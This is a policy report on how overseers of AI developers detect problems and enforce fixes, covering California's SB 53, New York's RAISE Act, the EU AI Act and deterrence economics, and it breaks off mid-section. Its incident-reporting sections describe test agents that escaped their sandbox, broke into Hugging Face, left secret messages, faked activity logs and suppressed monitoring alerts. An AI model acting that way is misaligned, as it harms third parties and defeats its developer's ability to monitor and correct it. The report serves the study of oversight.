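# How well funders, regulators and compute authorities turn monitoring findings into corrective action at AI developers

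## What counts as a finding, a corrective action and a remedy?

AI developers need money, legal permission to sell their products and large amounts of computing power. The bodies that supply or control these things often monitor the developers too. In this report, an overseer is a funder, regulator or compute authority with some power over an organisation it monitors. Overseers learn of problems through reports, audits, complaints and tests, but the developer may not change anything as a result. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, the record of what happens after a problem is found dates mostly from 2025 and 2026. Much of the evidence on the steps between a problem and its repair therefore comes from older fields, such as grant auditing and nursing-home inspection, where someone has gone back to check whether problems were fixed.

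### Overseers and their levers

Funders enforce their terms through money, and US federal agencies can do so in graded steps. Under the eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* (2026), a section of the US government's online code of regulations, an agency may first attach specific conditions to the award of a recipient that breaks its terms. If the agency determines that conditions cannot fix the breach, it may disallow costs, withhold payments until the recipient takes corrective action, suspend or terminate the award, refuse further funding, or start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards. Escalation means moving from a mild response to a stronger one when a problem persists.

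Regulators work through legal orders. *Article 93* (2026), a part of the EU's AI Act published by the European Commission, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before any request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A case can therefore end before anyone has checked whether the provider kept its commitments.

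A compute authority decides who may use or buy large amounts of computing power, by allocating time on machines or by licensing exports. It can act against a developer by restricting access, but the country that hosts the machines may not control access to them. Amro Awad, an engineer whose work the University of Oxford (2026) presented to the UK parliament, found that foreign cloud providers own and operate most of the large computing infrastructure in Britain through a "control plane", the layer from which an operator manages its machines. Awad, who was concerned about national dependence, warned that the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. The finding shows that access can be restricted, but not whether anyone would restrict it for a developer that broke a rule.

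Outside testers, meaning government institutes or independent evaluators that test a developer's models, work by agreement and usually have no power to make the developer act on their findings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and describes the improvements the center hopes for as "voluntary". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticized the UK's AI Security Institute on the same grounds in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group credits the security institute with world-class technical capacity but describes it as reliant on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory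 action.

A tester can tell people what it finds. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats this "audit advocacy", in which auditors inform an audience that may then press for change, as the sanction stage of an audit. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a US bill introduced on 10 November 2026 would go further by generally making the release of powerful models depend on the developer carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations, which would turn the agency from a tester into a regulator. As of mid-November the bill was in committee, and the presidential order then in force, dated 2 June, expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

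An arrangement can also leave the power to enforce corrections inside the company. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six large AI companies signed in September 2026, third-party auditors examine a company's controls and a committee of its own board enforces any repairs. Even a strict board committee is not an overseer, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

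### The steps from problem to remedy

A finding is a recorded conclusion that an organisation broke a rule, missed a commitment or created a risk. US government auditors build one from four elements. *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, published by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists them as criteria, condition, cause and effect. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* defines the criteria as what ought to be the case and the condition as what is the case. The cause explains the gap between them, and the effect is the gap's actual or potential consequence. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it, but releases one untested because a deadline moved. That model turns out to write working attack code. Here the promise is the criteria, the untested release is the condition,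 the moved deadline is the cause and the attack code is the effect. An auditor who leaves out the cause can still report the broken promise, but has little basis for recommending what to change.

Five steps lead from a problem to its remedy. First, a tester, an employee, a user or the developer notices that something is wrong. Second, someone with power over the developer must hear of it through whatever reporting channel exists. Third, that person or body must decide to act. US grant law calls this step a "management decision". LegalFix's *Management decision*, a copy of the 2019 rule, defines it as a written decision to the recipient on what corrective action is necessary. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the awarding agency to issue one as part of its follow-up.

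Some rules give the overseer no discretion. Under the US standards against sexual abuse in prisons, a single mark of "Does Not Meet Standard" automatically starts a 180-day correction period (eCFR, *Audit corrective action plan*, 2026). Most overseers have more choice. They may choose enforcement, meaning the use of a formal power after a finding, such as an order, a fine, a lawsuit, a suspension or the withdrawal of money. They may also send an informal letter, or do nothing because of cost, doubt or politics.

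Corrective action, the fourth step, is a change the organisation makes in response to a finding, whether or not anyone ordered it. Legal definitions differ in borderline cases, which affects any count of corrective actions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), on product safety and compliance, covers any action a business takes to end a breach, and calls the action a "voluntary measure" if no authority required it. The American definition for grants, in a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service glossary, is wider because it also includes showing that the finding is invalid or does not warrant action. That is fair to a wrongly accused recipient, but a count using this definition will include cases in which nothing changed.

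Verification is the last step, because a corrective action becomes a remedy only once someone has checked it and shown that the problem is gone. EU product law requires part of this. National authorities must have procedures for verifying that a business has taken the required corrective action, but a business can take that action without removing the problem. Product recalls are an example. About half of the more than 2,000 alerts on dangerous products that EU countries exchange each year concern recalls, according to the European Commission's *EU guide on the Recall process from A to Z*, yet the proportion of products that companies recover from consumers is generally low. Most of the dangerous products can therefore stay in people's homes even when a company has carried out a recall in full.

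US law on foreign investment has a stricter test. An agreement to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author's team negotiated such agreements. The article says the White House accord's wording fails this test. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt controls, so no inspector could show that they had broken the accord.

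### A worked example

The share of problems that end in a remedy is the product of the chances of getting through each step, given that the problem got through the one before:

P(remedied) = P(detected) × P(reported to someone with power, given detected) × P(acted on, given reported) × P(fixed, given acted on)

The last factor covers both corrective action and verification, so a problem counts as fixed only once the fix has been checked. In an invented example, someone detects 60 of 100 problems at AI developers. Of those 60, 30 reach a body with power over the developer. That body acts on 12, and 6 of those end in a verified fix. The four factors are therefore 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is 0.06.

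Now suppose that a government can improve one step and leave the rates at the others as they are.

| Invented scenario | Detected | Reach someone with power | Lead to action | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Detection raised to 90 | 90 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Detection raised to 100 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Rate of action doubled | 60 | 30 | 24 | 12 |

Raising detection from 60% to 90% yields 9 fixes. Doubling the rate of action, from 40% to 80% of the problems reported, yields 12, which is more than even perfect detection would yield. Because the factors are multiplied, a 50% improvement in any of them produces 50% more fixes, but some have more room to grow than others. A detection rate of 60% can increase by at most 67%, while a rate of action of 40% can increase by up to 150%. The ranking could reverse with other starting numbers, and the arithmetic leaves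 out what each improvement would cost.

The assumption that the other rates stay constant is also doubtful, and it could be wrong in either direction. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, predicts that regulators will have an easier job if more information flows and evaluations of AI systems improve. On that view, better detection also produces better evidence, which raises the rate of action, so the table understates the benefit of detection. But if an overseer's fixed staff can handle only 12 cases a year, raising detection to 90 brings it 45 reports instead of 30, and it still acts on 12. The number of fixes stays at 6 unless the extra reports help it choose better cases. The benefit of more testing therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone has the capacity to use the results.

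### Problems of measurement

The example assumes 100 problems, but nobody knows the total for a real developer, since undetected problems leave no record. *Can AI be Accountable?* notes that an auditor must first establish that there is an AI system to examine, which is not always clear. Published success rates therefore count from a later stage, and the choice of stage greatly affects the rate. In the example, the same 6 fixes are 6% of all problems, 10% of those detected, 20% of those reported and 50% of those acted on.

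GAO keeps one of the better records of this sort. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Congress and federal agencies had addressed 1,662 (77%) of the 2,148 recommendations and other matters from its work on duplication and savings since 2011, 1,538 of them fully. The figure after five years for its recommendations across government was also 77%, according to a letter reproduced by NASA Watch (2026). These rates are high, but the recipients are public bodies that answer to Congress. The rates also cover only what happened after GAO made a recommendation, so they don't measure how many problems its auditors missed.

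Findings closed only on paper are a second source of error. The eCFR's *Audit Requirements* (2026) lets a grant recipient list a finding as no longer warranting action if two years have passed since the audit report was submitted, the agency is not following up, and the agency never issued a management decision. A finding can therefore be dropped partly because the agency did not act on it.

Inspectors who re-examined closed cases have often found little evidence that the problem was corrected. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reported in 2019 that seven state agencies had not always verified corrections at nursing homes. For 326 of 700 sampled deficiencies, the agencies lacked adequate evidence that the home had corrected the deficiency. Six of the seven accepted a home's correction plan as confirmation when the deficiency was less serious. The homes may well have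 corrected some of the 326, so that figure is an upper limit on the number left uncorrected in the sample.

Other inspectors general have found outright failures. EPA OIG's *The EPA Failed to Complete Corrective Actions as Certified* (2022) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency certified corrective actions as complete when they were not. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016) reports that an inspector general re-examined four audit reports at the Department of Energy and found that, in three of them, officials had closed recommendations although the corrective actions were "incomplete or ineffective". Four reports are too few to give a rate, but they show that marking a recommendation "closed" in a tracking system is weak evidence of a remedy.

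One guard against this is to have someone other than the person responsible for a problem decide when it is fixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes this for audits within AI companies. The responsible manager reports that the repair is done, the auditors check it, and the restrictions lift only when the auditors record the status "Remediation Verified". Even an independent check can be inadequate if the standard is poor. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites research on New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit may meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias.

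The remaining difficulty is knowing whether the overseer caused a fix, since a developer may have acted because its own engineers found the fault, customers complained or a newspaper asked about it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that in 2020 users noticed that Twitter's automatic image cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones, and that their informal public experiments were the first audits of the system. An agency that opened a file on the system in the same month could have counted any later change as its own success. If developers would have made 4 of the 6 fixes in the worked example anyway, oversight produced only 2.

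A change labelled "voluntary" may still result from oversight, because a company may make it to avoid an order it expects. Oversight can also prevent problems when a developer takes more care because it expects an inspection, and such cases are never counted in the 100. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare developers under oversight with similar developers without it, which is hard because so few frontier developers exist.

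## How do overseers learn that something is wrong?

Overseers of frontier developers seldom see problems firsthand. The developer controls the machines its models run on and its staff design most of the tests, so an overseer usually learns of trouble from someone else, such as the developer, an auditor, an employee, a user, a victim or a journalist. In July 2026 the source was a victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. No reporting law could have made OpenAI report the attack during those days, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

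### Self-reports under California's SB 53

Until recently developers decided what to tell governments about incidents, and some did not publish how they would decide. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public information on any Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI described formal response plans with thresholds for escalation.

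California made some reports compulsory from 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident. Any of four events qualifies:

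- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authority, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

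"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

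Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to injury, death or catastrophic damage. The San Francisco Public Press summed up the rule for hacking as "no harm, no need to report". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not. California narrowed its definition late in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments meant to answer the bill's opponents limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

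The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, so the emergency office may not be the first to hear of the most urgent cases. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the full text of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists what the reporting form must include: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The list does not include the cause of the incident or what the developer has done about it, so an official would have to ask whether the developer had fixed the problem.

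The public will learn much less. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the emergency office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not provide for a public count before then.

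A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that lawmakers cut the cap from $10 million. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers below the revenue threshold have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

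### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

State officials concluded that it was not. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Neither remark specifies which part of the definition the break-in failed to meet.

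KQED says the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims overstate the statute's limits. The law's deception trigger, which concerns models that deceive their developer, requires no injury. The exclusion for evaluations appears only in that trigger, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack but none to leave the test environment or attack another company. This test was not obviously designed to make the models deceive OpenAI.

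The break-in doesn't seem to meet the three triggers that depend on harm, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage near $1 billion. It may meet the deception trigger, though. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the AI evaluator METR, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring.

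The question then is whether the agents' conduct demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and joined a cyberattack that no human had ordered. The statute lists both autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as dangerous conduct. But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which is far less serious than causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not define "materially increased" or give a baseline for measuring the increase. Snow's conclusion is defensible on this ground, but much weaker if it rests on the exclusion for evaluations.

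The vagueness matters because the developer applies the definition first. If its lawyers decide that the risk did not materially increase, it files nothing, and the emergency office has no report to review. A later case could test the definition without a dispute over evaluations. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries an Associated Press account of the state's lawsuit, notes that in early October OpenAI reported finding that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also filed one with the state.

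The state says it learned of other incidents from OpenAI itself. Its complaint of 16 November 2026 alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These were reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If that is right, other developers may have similar records that no overseer has seen.

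Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would help detect such conduct, but lawmakers would also have to widen the definition of a reportable incident for the state to receive the results.

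### Faster deadlines in New York and the European Union

New York has adopted California's four triggers almost word for word, so a similar break-in would raise the same questions there. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs more in timing. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. Because of the second condition, the 72 hours can begin before the developer finishes its inquiry, whereas in California a developer might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident while its inquiry is still running.

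New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that aligned the RAISE Act with California's law on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, and large frontier developers must pay its running costs. The office must consider passing reports to the state attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

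The EU's reporting duty is older and sets a lower threshold for harm. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

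The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has 2 days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California permits but does not require a developer to amend its report. The Code's schedule lets the AI Office follow a case through to the correction, though the developer still provides the account of that correction.

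| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
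| Follow-up reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |
| Official annual summary | From 2027 | From 2028 | Not part of the reporting duty |

The break-in at Hugging Face looks closer to reportable under the Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, because the Code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. This is still arguable, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and KQED reports that one of the models involved was a pre-release version. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not described as pre-release.

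### Periodic reports, audits and inspections

Periodic reports do not depend on anyone declaring an incident. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, whereas in New York the state's office must agree to any other schedule. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it may redact to protect trade secrets or security. Because the developer decides what to assess and writes the summary, both will probably omit dangers that its staff have not thought of.

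Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against its published documents. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that this called for specific protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A developer that writes its own rules can therefore make a breach hard to establish by wording them loosely.

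Audits are meant to reduce this dependence on the developer's word. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. But the law's provisions for verification are weak, and lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, before passing the bill. Illinois went further in 2026 with the first US law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

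On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate who may conduct an audit but do not require a developer to obtain one to do business in the state. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore overstates them. Auditors must register from 2029, though a later executive order brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors' reports must cover results and remediation measures, which SB 53's incident form does not cover.

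An auditor who needs the developer's permission can see only what the developer agrees to show. OpenAI let the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents' behaviour, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore got a detailed account of the agents' behaviour but almost no independent evidence on whether OpenAI had corrected it. Payment can also distort an audit. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors under-reported pollution at factories that had chosen and paid them.

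In an inspection, the overseer chooses the questions and gathers the evidence itself. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review developers' reports, but gives it no power to enter a developer's premises or demand its logs. California's attorney general has wider powers under other laws and, according to IBTimes UK, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Such powers produce evidence that a developer would not volunteer, but an overseer normally needs some reason to use them, and in the Hugging Face case the subpoena came about three months after the public disclosures. According to Mondaq, Newsom's executive order of 18 September raises the possibility of a more permanent presence, with state-credentialed verifiers on site at frontier AI companies.

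### Complaints and whistleblowers

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports but only allows it to review the public's, and New York's act makes the same distinction. This is probably because officials expect weaker evidence from the public. Users can see what a released product does but not what happens in a developer's internal tests, and few could show that an event meets any of the four triggers.

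Article 89 of the AI Act gives companies that build products on someone else's model ("downstream providers") a formal right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. The complaint must set out the facts, the rules concerned and the company's reasons. These companies often know the model well from testing it in their own products, but they depend on the provider for access to it, which gives them a reason not to complain. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Anyone else who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority.

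Employees can know about failures that outsiders never hear about. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for disclosing such problems. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to deal with the issue, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has broken SB 53. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

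According to the San Francisco Public Press, this protection excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. The gap is somewhat smaller for employees, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. That law covers an engineer outside the safety team who reports a false safety statement, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. This could be common, since so many dangerous events fall outside SB 53's reporting rules.

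Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. This process can lead a developer to correct a problem without any overseer hearing of it. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year from 2027. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

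The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches in any official EU language, anonymously if they choose. They can also exchange messages with the office afterwards, which helps because anonymous tips often lack the detail needed to act until someone can question the sender. The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, more than eight months after the tool opened. The directive covers contractors and board members, whom SB 53 leaves out.

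### Victims and the press

A victim holds evidence that the developer does not control. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and published an account on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its part in it. But a victim may not know who was behind an attack, and Hugging Face's first account did not name OpenAI. Smaller organisations may not notice an intrusion at all. The law can also require more disclosure from victims than from developers. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED points out, but no comparable rule required developers to tell the public when their models did the hacking.

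Journalists can find cases that neither side has announced. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in early September 2026 to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Nobody had disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not cover it. Reporters depend on leaks, public traces and people willing to talk, and cannot compel a company to hand over its logs. Their coverage also focuses on the companies that disclose the most. When KQED published its article in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, which is weak evidence of how often the others had them.

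## Why would an overseer that knows of a problem fail to act?

Economists and sociologists have proposed explanations for why overseers fail to act on problems they know about. Most come from work on pollution control, nursing homes and foreign aid published between the 1960s and the 2000s. This work shows how each cause could operate, but not how common it is among overseers of AI developers. Some of it also suggests that an overseer can be right not to act.

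### The deterrence calculation

Inaction in one case can affect others, because developers may take the chance of a penalty into account when they decide whether to comply. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the economics of pollution enforcement, applies the same reasoning to firms. A firm complies if complying costs no more than the penalty it expects for a breach:

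cost of complying ≤ P(detected) × P(acted on, given detected) × penalty

Suppose a safety test would cost a developer $20 million, and an overseer detects half of all skipped tests and acts on a fifth of those. One skipped test in ten then leads to a penalty. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the developer expects to pay at most $100,000 for skipping the test, and it skips the test. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. With a fine of that size, the expected penalty is $90 million, so the developer runs the test.

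| Penalty | Expected penalty if the overseer acts on 4% of detected breaches | If it acts on 20% | If it acts on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $900 million | $18 million | $90 million | $450 million |

With the $900 million fine, the developer complies if the overseer acts on at least 4.4% of the breaches it detects. But if the fine is capped at $1 million, the developer skips the test however diligent the overseer is, unless one decision produces a very large number of violations. At the starting rates, the expected penalty would reach $20 million only if 200 violations were penalised together.

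The calculation leaves out the harm a penalty does to a company's reputation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes it in a similar example for India's data protection law. Complying costs a firm 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), while a sanction costs 250 crore in fines and 100 crore in lost reputation. The firm complies if the chance of a sanction is above about 3%. It concludes that the weak point is the data protection board's capacity to detect breaches, and that an under-resourced board would lead to non-compliance even under a well-drafted law.

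Even when regulators catch a firm, the fine can be too low to make the violation unprofitable. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of civil violations of the US Clean Air Act, estimates that the firm still profited after paying its fine in 36% of cases, and in almost every case where the violation was large.

Becker did not conclude that the state should punish every offence, because catching and punishing people costs money. His formula for the total loss to society is:

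L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, D the net harm they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p the chance of conviction and f the punishment. The last term is the cost of the punishments themselves, and b is close to zero for fines, since the money passes from the offender to the state. If offenders care only about the average penalty, the state can halve p, double f and deter just as many offenders for less money. The cheapest policy is then a very large fine that the state rarely imposes.

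Two things limit this policy. Becker noted a widespread view that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, in which case halving the chance and doubling the punishment would lead to more offences. Penalties are also limited in size, because a statute may cap them and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Heyes describes large companies that put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which protects the rest of the company from liability.

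### Why firms may comply when fines are small

American firms in the 1980s appeared to comply with pollution law most of the time, although the deterrence calculation alone would predict that they ignored it. Heyes reports that in an average year Connecticut recorded about 800 violations and penalized 21 of them, with an average penalty of $221. The economist Winston Harrington suggested in 1988 that firms comply to avoid the closer scrutiny that can follow a violation, even if they would escape a large fine.

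In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the trusted group, and a firm caught breaking the rules there pays little or no fine but moves to the strict group. Firms in the strict group face frequent inspections and higher fines, and a firm that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the trusted group.

In one version of the experiment in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), the prospect of leaving a strictly inspected group makes compliance worthwhile for a firm, although the fine alone does not. Complying costs 200 per period. Inspectors check 20% of trusted firms and fine violators 50; they check 50% of strict-group firms and fine violators 300. A strict-group firm that violates therefore expects a fine of 150 per period, which is less than the cost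 of complying. But if it complies and inspectors check it, it has a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group, where violating costs an average of only 10 per period. With each future period counting 10% less than the one before, a strict-group firm expects a total cost of about 877 if it complies until it returns to the trusted group, and 1,500 if it never complies.

In the model, firms with moderate costs comply only while the regulator doesn't trust them. With the numbers above, such a firm would be in the strict group, and so comply, about 31% of the time. That isn't high, but fines alone would produce no compliance. When Cason and Gangadharan tested these settings on students, they complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the trusted group, a smaller difference than the model predicts.

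Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. The high compliance Harrington set out to explain may also be overstated, since agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they can show otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 GAO estimate that only 3% of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits actually were.

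Harrington's argument still matters for judging an overseer that doesn't fine a developer for a first breach. If the overseer then demands more documents from the developer or tests its models more often, it may be enforcing the rules cheaply. If its scrutiny stays the same, the developer has lost nothing. California's emergency office is poorly placed to increase scrutiny in this way, since SB 53 gives it no power of inspection.

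### Escalation and unused threats

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends that regulators treat enforcement as a pyramid. An agency starts at the broad base with persuasion. If the firm does not comply, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. If the firm reforms, the agency returns to persuasion. Most cases should end near the base, because the firm can see what will follow if it refuses to comply.

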